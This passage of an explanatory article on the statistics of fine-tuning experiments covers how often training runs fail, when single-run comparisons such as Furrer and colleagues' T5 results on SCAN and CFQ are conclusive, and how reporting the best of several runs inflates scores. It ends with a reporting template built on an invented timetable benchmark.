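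Changing the settings can also lower the failure rate. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on 100 examples with two recipes. The first failed in 21% of runs. The second, which trained for longer at half the learning rate, failed in 2%, with an upper bound of 6.5% on the failure rate. This fits the advice of Mosbach and colleagues to train for longer with a small learning rate. But the second recipe also used a different prompt and larger LoRA matrices in more parts of the network, so longer training alone may not explain the improvement. Qwen3-14B didn't fail under either recipe.

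### Failures that never reach the reader

Model cards, the pages that describe published models, rarely contain the information needed to estimate how often a run fails. In October 2026 Choi and colleagues examined 300 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They chose the top 100 and a random 200 of the rest. Of the 300 models, 296 had cards. Three of those cards gave results from more than one training run, and none gave a failure rate.

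In the random sample, 65% of the cards listed the training settings, 56% listed a seed (usually 42) and 73% reported evaluation scores. A reader could often repeat the training as described without knowing how likely it was to work. Two cards in the survey disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds. About half of the random sample used a template that the training software fills in automatically, so adding a list of runs to it would reach many publishers. Publishers would still have little reason to report failed runs, and an outsider can't confirm that a publisher counted every run.

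Research papers sometimes exclude failed runs from their results. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) compares fine-tuning methods for BERT-large by discarding failed runs and averaging five successful ones. This is a reasonable way to measure how well the methods perform when they work, but the average no longer reflects how often they fail. *S0 Tuning* (2026) tests a LoRA recipe in which one of ten seeds collapsed, and reports a mean gain of 2.1 points with that run and 7.3 without it.

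A failed run still counts when a repeat with the same seed succeeds. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), one of eight LoRA runs on a billion-parameter model scored 0.0%, and a second run with the same seed scored 75.6%. The seed alone therefore didn't cause the failure, and a user could get the same failure with any seed. The paper includes the failed run in its main result. One failure in eight runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 41%, at 90% confidence.

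### When 22 runs are affordable, and when they are not

A card with 22 runs takes 22 times the compute of a single run, but that is still little for small models. On the researchers' hardware, 22 runs took 2.6 minutes for BERT-base and 58 minutes for Qwen3-14B. Running all 36 recipes 59 times each took about 30 GPU-hours. For a BERT-base recipe with 3,000 steps instead of 120, 22 runs would take about an hour.

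The value of doing 22 runs depends on how the trained model will be used. A user who has labelled data can test each model and train again if it fails, which takes 1/(1 − β) runs on average. For the RoBERTa-large recipe that is about 1.26 runs, so failures add only about a quarter to the training needed, and measuring the failure rate precisely would take far more runs than it would save. The case for 22 runs is much stronger when a company retrains automatically for each customer or update without testing every model, or when many people will reuse the same recipe on the same data.

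For a model with billions of weights and a long training schedule, 22 runs may not be feasible. The researcher can still report the number of failures, the number of runs and the upper bound on the failure rate. Fewer runs are needed if the researcher decides in advance to tolerate a higher failure rate. Eleven runs without a failure are enough to claim a rate of at most 20%, and seven are enough for 30%.

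A few runs can be enough to prove that a training recipe sometimes fails, but not to show that another recipe is safe. *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque, 2026) compares ordinary training with several kinds of distillation, in which a small model also learns from a larger model's answers. The small model has 1.5 billion weights and is trained to choose the right software function for a request. Two of the five runs with one standard kind of distillation fell below 55% accuracy, while none of the six ordinary runs did. If the method made no difference, both failures would still be among those five runs 18% of the time. The paper describes two other kinds of distillation as free of collapse, but each was run only four times, so the failure rate of either could be as high as 44%.

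Checking a run's training loss catches many collapses without any extra data. Mosbach and colleagues found that the loss barely moved in failed BERT runs on RTE, staying near ln 2 (about 0.69), which is the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, the failed run ended with a loss of 1.65, compared with about 0.02 for the other seven. Training loss can't identify a model that fits its training examples but scores below the bar on new ones, which is the more likely kind of failure on a generalization split.

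Earlier experience with similar recipes can also help make up for having few runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using prior knowledge when an event has not yet occurred in a small sample. They show that Bayesian priors meant to be neutral give very different results in this case. After ten trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability can range from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. They recommend openly stating what is already known and using it in the estimate.

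Suppose related recipes suggest a failure rate of about 10%, and a researcher counts that experience as ten earlier runs with one failure. After five clean runs of the new recipe, the 90% upper limit on its failure rate is 15%, compared with 37% from those five runs alone. This limit is only as reliable as the comparison with the older recipes. BERT-base had no failures in 59 runs, but 20 in 29 when the data and the number of steps changed, so experience from another dataset should count as a few runs at most.

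## Judging comparisons that rest on single runs

Many published tables mix averages over several runs with scores from a single run. Furrer and colleagues' accuracy table is a good test case because it has both kinds of result for models of the same family. They fine-tuned five sizes of T5 (small, base, large, 3B and 11B) and also trained T5-small from random weights. They ran most settings five times, but ran the three largest models only once on each of the seven SCAN splits other than MCD, which gives 21 single-run results.

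They did not expect the single runs to affect the overall results, because the variance in the repeated runs was "relatively small". This doesn't explain every missing ± in the table. T5-small and T5-base have no ± on the length split, and T5-3B and T5-11B have none on SCAN MCD, where the text implies five runs. Those scores may also come from single runs, or the table may omit their spread.

### The threshold for two single runs

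Suppose two recipes are equally good and their scores have the same standard deviation s. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and in 95% of cases it lies within

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s.

Two single runs therefore have to differ by more than about 2.8 standard deviations for the gap to count as evidence. There is no standard deviation for T5-11B or T5-3B on the seven splits, so a reader has to use one from a smaller T5 model. The table below compares the gap between the two models with the thresholds given by three possible choices of standard deviation. Three of the splits hold out a pattern, such as any verb followed by "around right", and the "Add turn left" split holds out combinations with one command.

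| Split | T5-11B | T5-3B | Gap | Threshold, T5-base's spread | Threshold, T5-small's spread | Threshold, T5-small without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 91.1 | 76.6 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Add turn left | 87.9 | 65.1 | 22.8 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 42.7 |
| Around right | 49.2 | 27.4 | 21.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| Opposite right | 99.1 | 90.0 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 28.8 | 24.1 |

On "Right", T5-base has a standard deviation of 1.8 points and T5-small one of 8.9. The gap of 14.5 points is almost three times the threshold based on T5-base's spread but well below the one based on T5-small's, so whether it passes depends entirely on which model's spread is used. The same is true of "Opposite right". On "Add turn left", the gap passes with the spread of either pre-trained model, and on "Around right" it passes with all three spreads. T5-large also beat T5-3B on "Around right", by 46.8%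 to 27.4%, and that gap passes all three thresholds.

These thresholds treat s as known. Accounting for the fact that s is estimated from only five runs raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.9. With T5-small's standard deviation, the threshold for "Add turn left" becomes 22.8 points, which equals the gap. The gap on "Around right" still exceeds the threshold with every T5 standard deviation. But an ordinary Transformer in the same table had a standard deviation of 10.9 points on that split, and using that value would raise the threshold to at least 30 points.

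### Whether the small spread carries over to larger models

"Relatively small" describes T5-base well, as its standard deviation is at most 1.8 points on the six splits where the table gives one. For T5-small, the standard deviation is 5.8 points on "Add turn left", 8.9 on "Right" and 10.4 on "Opposite right". These are between 5 and 52 times T5-base's values on the same splits, well above the factor of 3.1 needed for significance. Two neighbouring sizes of one model can therefore vary by very different amounts from run to run, and the SCAN results don't show which of the two the larger models resemble.

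Part of the difference comes from the ceiling at 100%. T5-base averages 99.2% on "Opposite right", which leaves its runs little room to differ, while T5-small averages 58.2%. On "Add jump", T5-base scores 99.5% with a reported standard deviation of 0.0. Taken literally, that sets the threshold at zero, so any gap between two larger models would count as real. The ceiling can't explain the difference on "Right", where T5-small has both the higher mean and the larger spread.

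CFQ is the benchmark on which Furrer and colleagues did repeat runs of the larger models, so it allows a direct test of their argument. The printed 95% interval is ±0.6 points for T5-small, ±1.3 for T5-base, ±1.5 for T5-large, ±4.2 for T5-3B and ±4.3 for T5-11B. On each of the three MCD splits, T5-11B's interval is at least six times as wide as T5-small's. Furrer and colleagues say they repeated "most" settings five times, so the largest models may have had fewer runs. If T5-11B had only three, the smaller number of runs would double its interval, but its scores would still vary about three times as much as T5-small's. The small models would therefore have been a poor guide to the large ones on CFQ. The spread on "Right" may not follow the same pattern, but there is little reason to assume that it stays small for the larger models.

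### The CFQ record

The paper's main result is that T5-11B with a simplified output format reached 42.1% accuracy on the CFQ MCD splits, up from the previous best of 18.9%. T5-11B without the simplified format scored 40.9%. The question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" normally needs four database clauses, one for each pair. In the simplified format, the model writes a single clause, {M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}, and a program expands it into the full query.

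| Split | T5-11B | T5-11B, simplified output |
|---|---|---|
| MCD1 | 61.4 ± 4.8 | 61.6 ± 12.3 |
| MCD2 | 30.1 ± 2.2 | 31.3 ± 12.8 |
| MCD3 | 31.2 ± 5.7 | 33.3 ± 2.3 |
| Mean, as printed | 40.9 ± 4.3 | 42.1 ± 9.1 |
| Mean, recalculated for fixed splits | 40.9 ± 2.6 | 42.1 ± 6.0 |

The printed interval for the mean appears to be the plain average of the three intervals above it. The paper doesn't describe the calculation, but averaging also reproduces the printed values, apart from rounding, for T5-small and T5-3B on CFQ and for three models on SCAN.

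Averaging the three intervals overstates the uncertainty about how the model does on these three splits. Combining them with the formula for fixed splits gives ±6.0 with the simplified output and ±2.6 without it. The two models differ by 1.2 points, with an interval of about ±6.5, so the simplified format could have raised T5-11B's accuracy by several points or lowered it. The comparison that produced the record therefore doesn't show that the format helps, though Furrer and colleagues report clear gains from it for an ordinary Transformer.

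Csordás and colleagues report a mean of 0.20 ± 0.14 on the same splits, next to an earlier result of 0.19 ± 0.01. Their Transformer scored 0.40, 0.10 and 0.11 on the three splits, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 on each. Treating all 15 scores as one sample gives a standard deviation of 0.14, which mostly measures how much harder the second and third splits are than the first. The three-split average would vary by only about 0.005 between seeds. All four of their model variants have the same ± 0.14, although the variation between runs differs by variant. A reader who took the two ± values for the same quantity would think the new models were far less stable than the old ones.

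### Which of the conclusions survive

Furrer and colleagues' claim that pre-training helps on CFQ is well supported. Pre-training raised T5-small's accuracy from 21.4% to 28.0%, and the intervals with and without it don't overlap on any of the three splits. With the splits held fixed, the gain is 6.6 points, plus or minus about 1.1. Each step in model size from T5-small to T5-3B also raised accuracy by more than the uncertainty in the intervals. The gain from T5-3B (40.2%) to T5-11B (40.9%) is far too small to show which model is better.

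On SCAN's "Add jump" split, pre-training raised T5-small's accuracy from 1.4% to 84.1%, more than any plausible variation between runs could explain. The four larger models all scored between 98.3% and 99.5%, which is too close for single runs to rank them. The table bolds every result within 0.5 points of the best, but a 0.5-point gap between single runs is informative only if the standard deviation across runs is below 0.2 points.

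Pre-training seems to hurt on the length split. The model without it averaged 19.4%, while the five pre-trained models scored between 2.0% and 14.4%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because all five sizes scored lower, by 5 to 17 points. The shared training length, which the researchers chose using an easy split, could still be part of the cause.

The remark that relative performance is not strongly correlated across SCAN splits rests on two examples. In the first, the Evolved Transformer, a variant designed by automated search, does worse than the standard Transformer on "Around right" (30.2% against 53.3%) but better on "Opposite right" (11.6% against 3.0%). The standard deviations in this comparison reach 28 points, and with five runs each, neither difference is significant. The conclusion still holds because the second example is much stronger. T5-small does better than the standard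 Transformer on "Add jump" (84.1% against 1.0%) but worse on "Add turn left" (73.0% against 99.6%).

On SCAN MCD, T5-3B averages 11.6% and T5-11B averages 9.1%, but this 2.5-point gap is also inconclusive. If their scores vary between runs as much as T5-large's, a gap between two single-run averages over these three splits would have to exceed about 2.6 points to be conclusive.

Averaging over the seven other splits gives a firmer result, because each split had its own training run. T5-11B averages 75.4% and T5-3B 65.9%. This gap of 9.5 points exceeds the threshold, which is only about 6 points even if we assume T5-small's spread on every split for which the table gives one. T5-3B also scored below both T5-large and T5-11B on four of the seven splits, which would be unlikely if chance were the only cause. But Orhan's later runs of T5-3B averaged 76% on the same splits, as high as T5-11B's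 average here. The recipe used here probably suited T5-3B badly, in which case more runs of it would have repeated the error.

A pattern across many comparisons can be reliable even when most of the individual comparisons are not. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), full fine-tuning of models for brain-wave recordings gave a positive average gain in 23 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, but only five of those gains exceeded twice their standard deviation across seeds. If fine-tuning had no effect and the combinations were independent, 23 or more results would fall in the same direction about 0.5% of the time. The true figure is higher because the combinations share models and datasets. The study supports a general tendency for fine-tuning to help, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning helps in most of the individual combinations.

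### Borrowed spreads in other studies

*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) shows that one model's spread across seeds can be a misleading guide to another's. The study fine-tuned four models on the same chest X-ray task, first with seed 42 and then with three more seeds. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With seed 42, RadJEPA and CheXWorld tied at 0.616. Over the next three seeds, RadJEPA's score barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.001, while CheXWorld averaged 0.579 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The single run had hidden a clear difference. A reader who relied on RadJEPA's spread would also have accepted any gap above 0.003 as real, although CheXWorld's later average was 0.037 below its first score.

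How much a model's scores vary between runs may depend on the version from which training starts. *PRIOR* (2026) applied one reinforcement learning recipe to two fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 1.08 points for one version and 0.19 for the other. The first is about 5.7 times the second, but with three runs each, a ratio of up to 6.2 is compatible with equal spreads.

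The spread across seeds in a smaller model is sometimes a safe estimate of the spread in a larger one. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, reports standard deviations over three seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion weights and 0.5 or less for those with 32 billion. A researcher who used the smaller model's spread for the larger one would have been slightly too cautious. Doing the same with T5 on CFQ would have made the spread look several times smaller than it was.

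The variation between seeds also depends on the amount of training data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned a classifier on different fractions of a dataset. With all the data, four seeds gave accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9%. With 20% of the data, two seeds had a standard deviation of 1.59 points. The study therefore treats the 2.9-point gain from increasing the data from 20% to 35% as within the noise, and it does not judge gains measured from a size that had only one seed.

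The rule's cutoff is twice the standard deviation. Two single runs would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time even if there were no real difference. The standard deviations also often rest on only two seeds, too few for a reliable estimate. The most useful part of the rule is therefore that it isn't applied to sizes with only one seed.

### Thirty questions and one trained model

Research on reasoning models has a similar problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine published models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed used to pick the model's words. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, and AMC 2023, which has 40 questions.

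With a standard deviation of 5 points, two single evaluations have to differ by about 14 points, or four questions, before the difference can be distinguished from chance. If each model's score is an average over ten evaluations, the threshold falls to 4.4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. Hardware differences between computing clusters also changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. Similarly, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

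They then re-tested published methods under the same conditions. Nine of the models were made by training the same 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 further with reinforcement learning. That starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, scored between 0.2 and 2.6 points higher. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on the 2025 edition, and was the only one of the nine that the researchers judged robustly better.

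Some of the other verdicts are less clear-cut. A model called STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024, which Hochlehnert and colleagues judge not significant. An ordinary t test on their means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 2%. The gain would not be significant after correcting for testing nine models, and the gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points.

The repeated evaluations measure how much a model's score varies by chance when its weights stay the same. Each method is still represented by one published model, which usually means one training run. The results are good evidence that DeepScaleR's released model beats its starting point, but they can't show that the same recipe would work again. The broader finding that supervised fine-tuning helps has stronger support, because separate projects can partly substitute for repeated runs when the claim is about a general approach.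 Six models from several teams, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-weight model or a close relative, beat the baseline on both editions of AIME.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) repeated the training three times, with different seeds, for each of two methods in which a model learns from its own answers. One method selects the training answers by majority vote. On the same 175 problems, the model learned to solve 20 and lost the ability to solve 11 in the first run. It gained 19 and lost 29 in the second run, and gained 18 and lost 24 in the third. A paper based on only the first run would have reported an improvement, although the other two runs made the model worse. With the second method, STaR, the model gained more problems than it lost in all three runs.

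*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* initially compared recipes on one run each, which assumes that running the same recipe twice would give the same score. A later check showed that the reported differences were smaller than the noise. With the paper's standard deviation of 4.4 points, two single runs would have to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable from noise, almost twice the size of its largest effect.

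### LoRA and its variants under equal tuning

Dozens of papers propose improvements to LoRA. Two re-tests in 2026 asked whether the improvements survive a fair comparison.

In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants, trying a range of learning rates for each. All the runs used the same seed. Like Furrer and colleagues, they defend this in one sentence, saying that the general trends are robust to initialization. On GSM8K, the best variant scored 75.59% and plain LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of 1,319. At a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% and plain LoRA 52.8%, an 11-point gap that is hard to attribute to the seed.

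Using a single seed does little to weaken the main conclusion, that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of the variants, because luck is unlikely to hide large advantages in many variants at once. But luck could easily hide an advantage of half a point, so any ranking of the leading methods based on one seed can't be trusted.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared LoRA with nine variants and averaged three runs per setting in their experiments on two small models. They found that fewer than 30% of 64 earlier papers had tuned the learning rate, and only one had varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank (the size of LoRA's added matrices). With tuning, the best and worst methods differed by 0.84 points on mathematics problems for Qwen3-0.6B, and by 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B, on which they tested LoRA and four variants.

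Their table for Gemma-3-1B shows how a fixed learning rate can decide the winner. At a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 ± 0.4 | 13.7 ± 0.2 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 ± 0.9 | 15.5 ± 0.4 |
| Best rate for each | 20.5 ± 0.8 | 20.7 ± 0.8 |

PiSSA, which starts the added matrices from the main components of the original weights, wins by 4.6 points at the low learning rate and loses by 4.3 at the high one. Both differences are far larger than the variation between runs. A researcher who ran ten more seeds at a rate of 0.00002 would become more certain of a result that disappears with tuning.

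Three runs per method are too few to show that the tuned methods are equal. On Gemma-3-1B, plain LoRA scored 20.46 ± 0.79, and a variant that starts both added matrices at random scored 20.98 ± 0.33. The 95% interval for this 0.52-point difference runs from roughly −0.9 to +1.9 points, and at accuracies near 20%, an advantage of almost two points would be worth having. Lee and colleagues have good evidence against the large gains reported in earlier papers but little evidence about small ones.

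### When to accept one run, borrow a spread or run more

One run is enough when the gap is too large for any plausible spread to explain. Dividing the gap by 2.8 gives the standard deviation at which the gap would stop being significant. For T5-small with and without pre-training on "Add jump", this threshold is about 30 points, far above the standard deviation of any T5 model in the table. For T5-11B and T5-3B on "Right", it is only 5.2 points, and T5-small's standard deviation on the same split is larger than that. One run can also show that a recipe is able to reach a certain score, and it is enough when the question is about one released model.

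A single low score is less trustworthy than a single high one. A recipe that sometimes fails can score very badly by chance, as happened on COGS when the seed changed from 1 to 2, but chance rarely raises a model's score from near zero to 84%. If a surprising conclusion depends on one low score, that run is the first one worth repeating.

A borrowed spread is defensible when it comes from the same split, a closely related model, a similar recipe and a similar level of accuracy. If there are several candidates, the largest is the safe choice. The multiplier should depend on how many runs were used to estimate the spread, and is 3.9 for five runs and 6.1 for three. A spread from another split is much less useful, since T5-small's standard deviation is 1.0 point on "Around right" and 10.4 points on "Opposite right".

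A spread borrowed from other experiments is more reliable for dismissing a gap than for confirming one. If the gap is below the threshold calculated from the smallest relevant spread, as a gap of one problem on GSM8K is, it needs no explanation beyond run-to-run variation. If it exceeds the threshold calculated from the largest, it is reasonable to accept it provisionally. Extra runs are most useful when the gap falls between these two thresholds.

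For Furrer and colleagues, these are the comparisons of T5-11B and T5-3B on "Right", "Opposite right" and "Add turn left". Running both models four more times on these three splits would take 24 runs, compared with 84 to repeat all 21 single-run results. The new runs would also measure how much the large models vary, so there would be no need to borrow a figure from elsewhere. If both models' spreads are estimated from these runs, a gap must be 4.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant with two runs per model, 2.3 with three and 1.5 with five, so it makes little sense to stop at two. With five, the 14.5-point gap on "Right" would be significant even if the large models varied as much as T5-small.

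When scores vary little between runs, three runs per method can be enough to compare two methods. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared a new training method with a standard one on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same three seeds for both. The new method scored 87.88, 87.88 and 87.29, and the standard one scored 84.64, 84.18 and 84.79. The average gain was 3.15 points, with a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65 when the researchers paired the runs by seed. Pairing didn't narrow the interval, because seeds that were good for one method were no better for the other. Treating the six runs as independent would have given an interval of about 2.4 to 3.9. Researchers have to choose between the two calculations before seeing the results, because picking the narrower interval afterwards understates the uncertainty.

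## Selecting among runs and reporting the result

The highest score from several runs of one recipe tends to rise with the number of runs, even when the recipe hasn't improved, so publishing only that score can mislead readers.

### What picking the best run does to a score

If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n runs averages

μ + c_n × σ,

where c_n is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

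Suppose methods A and B have the same distribution of scores, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points. A research team runs its own method, A, ten times and the older method, B, once, then reports the best score for each. Each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so A comes out ahead 10 times in 11.

| Runs of A | Runs of B | Average lead of A, in points | Chance that A looks better |
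|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.1 | 91% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.4 | 77% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

Comparing the best runs of two methods with equal numbers of runs is fair only if their scores vary equally. With five runs each, picking the best run gains an average of 4.7 points over the mean score for a method with a standard deviation of 4 points, but 2.3 points for a method with a standard deviation of 2.

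*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this inflation on 2,047 datasets. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised the AUROC by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second gain is 1.6 times the first, as expected if scores are normally distributed across seeds. The study attributes the whole gain to noise that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the dataset's size, and considers the gain negligible at 5,000 examples. By that rule, though, a gain of 0.016 at the median size of 1,900 would still be about 0.010 at 5,000.

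Researchers often pick the run with the best validation score and report its test score. The expected test score is then

μ + ρ × c_n × σ,

where μ and σ now describe the test scores and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, derive this formula and measured ρ for two models. With fixed settings and different seeds, it was only 0.10 to 0.18, so picking the best of five runs would raise the test score by less than 0.2 points. When a reading-comprehension model's settings also varied at random, ρ was 0.83. The chosen run's test score then averaged 61.3% with one run to choose from, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with 20.

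Those two points are a real improvement in the chosen model, because the test data was not used to choose it. But they come from the search, so a rival method that had only one run would look worse by comparison than it is.

### Choosing a model and estimating a recipe

Picking the best run is reasonable when the aim is to get one good model. The researcher trains several models, keeps the one with the best validation score, and measures it on fresh data. That score is a fair estimate of the chosen model's performance, but not of what another run of the same recipe would achieve.

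Trying many seeds may also improve results only slightly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. The best seed beat the median seed by an average of 0.011 AUROC, while the best probe design beat the simplest by 0.109. Even the 0.011 overstates the gain from trying more seeds, because the researchers chose the best seed by its test score.

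To estimate what a recipe achieves, a researcher should use all the runs. If some runs were used to choose the settings, the reported runs should use new seeds. For example, *Across-Design Uncertainty in Short Pricing Panels* (2026), a statistical study of pricing, reserved separate ranges of seed numbers for choosing between methods and for the published results.

For someone who plans to train five models and deploy the best, the expected best score of five runs is more useful than the mean. Bajgar and colleagues recommend reporting the expected best of n runs, stating n, and estimating it from more than n runs so that it doesn't depend on one lucky score.

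### Expected validation performance

A search for good settings also picks the best of many scores. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting how the best validation score depends on the number of settings tried. Suppose a researcher has tried N random combinations of settings. For any smaller budget of n trials, the expected best score is approximately

Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n],

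where the sum runs over the different scores v, and P is the share of the N trials at or below v, or strictly below it. All n trials score at most v with probability P(V ≤ v)^n, so the bracket is the probability that v is the best of them. Plotting the result against n needs no further training.

If five trials scored 67, 69, 70, 71 and 73%, the curve starts at their mean, 70%, for one trial and rises to 71.1% for two and 72.3% for five.

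Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many trials each is given. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network on a film-review task with five classes. The best validation scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, so reporting only the best score would favor the network. With fewer than ten trials, though, logistic regression had the higher expected best score. It was also much faster, taking 1.6 seconds per trial on an ordinary processor, compared with 39 seconds on a GPU for the network.

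In another experiment, Dodge and colleagues used training time as the budget. An earlier paper had concluded that freezing the weights of ELMo, a pre-trained language model, worked better than fine-tuning them. Dodge and colleagues found the same for budgets of about six hours to a day. But fine-tuning did better with ten days, and simple word vectors did better than both with less than two hours.

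The curve can also suggest how much tuning went into an older result. To match the published score of a question-answering model called BiDAF, Dodge and colleagues needed an expected 55 trials, or 18 days of GPU time. The original paper hadn't reported how its authors chose the settings.

### Confidence bands for the curve

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove that the formula's estimates are too low on average. The formula assumes n scores are drawn with replacement, so the same trial can be drawn twice. For the five scores above, drawing without replacement raises the two-trial estimate from 71.1% to 71.4%. Tang and colleagues also tested bootstrap intervals for the curve, using 50 trials. By a budget of 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. A bootstrap can't draw a score higher than the best one observed,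 which is a serious limitation for estimating a maximum.

In *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), Lourie, Cho and He show that a curve without an interval can look convincing and still be badly misleading. They compared two text classifiers, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a simpler network called an MLP, using 25 random trials of each. The LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials according to the original formula and after 13 according to the corrected one. In a second sample of 25 trials each, the LSTM never overtook the MLP.

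Their solution is a confidence band around the curve, which they calculate in three steps:

1. Use the N observed scores to calculate upper and lower limits for F(y), the probability that one trial scores at most y. The limits must hold for all values of y at once.
2. Raise both limits to the power k. This gives limits for the best of k trials, because that best score is at most y with probability F(y)^k.
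3. Find the score at which each limit reaches one half. These two scores bound the median best score after k trials.

The third step also explains why the two samples disagreed. A single trial beats the median best of 20 only 3.4% of the time, so a sample of 25 trials contains, on average, less than one score that high. Lourie and colleagues found that bounding the curve up to k trials with 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × k trials, so bounding it up to ten trials takes about 63.

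As a rough guide, they call the evidence for a difference weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap over a meaningful part of the range. With 48 trials each on MNLI, they found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor, DeBERTa. They also compared tuning the number of epochs between one and four with leaving it at three, and found weak evidence that leaving it at three was better after accounting for compute.

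The bands contain the true curve exactly as often as stated if the trials are independent and ties between scores are impossible. Ties are common on a validation set of a few hundred examples, and Lourie and colleagues suggest a wider version of the bands for such data. A follow-up paper, *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025), finds that scores near the best settings follow a simple formula and uses it to calculate a confidence interval for the best score any settings could reach.

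### How papers use and report seeds

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 papers on language processing from 2015 to 2021 and judged the use of seeds risky in 48 of them. Of these, 24 used one fixed seed and 24 compared models by varying only the seed. The remaining 37 papers used seeds in ways Bethard considers safe: to select a model, combine several models, or measure how sensitive a model is to the seed.

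Bethard objects to the second group of 24 because changing the seed while keeping other settings fixed shows only a small part of what a model design can do. This is a good objection to claims about designs, as the comparison of LoRA and PiSSA showed, but a claim about one recipe, including its settings, calls for varying the seed.

Bethard also recommends tuning the random seed like any other setting, and cites the BERT study in which the best of 625 RTE runs beat published results. Part of that gain was luck, and the low correlations that Bajgar and colleagues measured suggest that tuning the seed often achieves little.

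The 85 papers come from the first 100 search results for papers that contain both "random seed" and "neural network", so they aren't a random sample. The review left out papers that never mention a seed, and Bethard suspects that many of those used a single seed.

More recent counts cover other fields and measure only whether papers report any spread. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), the share of papers in that field that report standard deviations rose from 36% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there. The study counts a paper if more than 30% of its results have a standard deviation, so a counted paper could still omit it for most of its results.

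Reporting is worse in medical imaging. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 papers on medical image segmentation from one 2023 conference. It found that 55% did not report variability, and only one paper gave confidence intervals. Among the papers that gave a standard deviation, 62% didn't explain how they had calculated it. Yet 83% of the 221 papers claimed to beat the best earlier results.

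To improve reporting, Dodge and colleagues published a checklist in 2019, after finding that only 10% of 50 conference papers gave the number of search trials and only 8% gave the range of settings searched. Several language-processing conferences later asked authors to fill in a version of it, though a "yes" on the form doesn't help readers much unless the paper also gives the details. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analyzes the answers for 10,405 submissions.

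### A reporting template

The template below combines these details. In it, a researcher fine-tunes a small and a large model on an invented benchmark of questions about train timetables. The test questions cover routes that don't appear in the training data.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 1,600 training questions, 200 validation questions from the same pool, 500 test questions on new routes |
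| Training length | 500 steps of 32 examples, or 10 epochs |
| How the length was chosen | Highest mean accuracy on the 200 validation questions, out of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps; small model only, seeds 1 to 3, nine runs |
| Reported runs | Small model: seeds 11 to 15. Large model: seed 11. Last checkpoint in every run |
| What the seed varied | Data order and dropout. The data, pre-trained weights and software stayed the same |
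| Interval | 95% t interval for the mean over runs; omits the choice of test questions |
| Failed runs | 0 of 5 (small) and 0 of 1 (large) below a bar of 40%, set in advance |
| Discarded runs | One: small model, seed 13, stopped at step 180 by a hardware fault and restarted before any scoring |

| Model | Accuracy of each run, % | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 61.2, 63.4, 58.8, 62.6, 64.0 | 62.0 | 59.4 to 64.6 |
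| Large | 66.8† | – | – |

† Single run.

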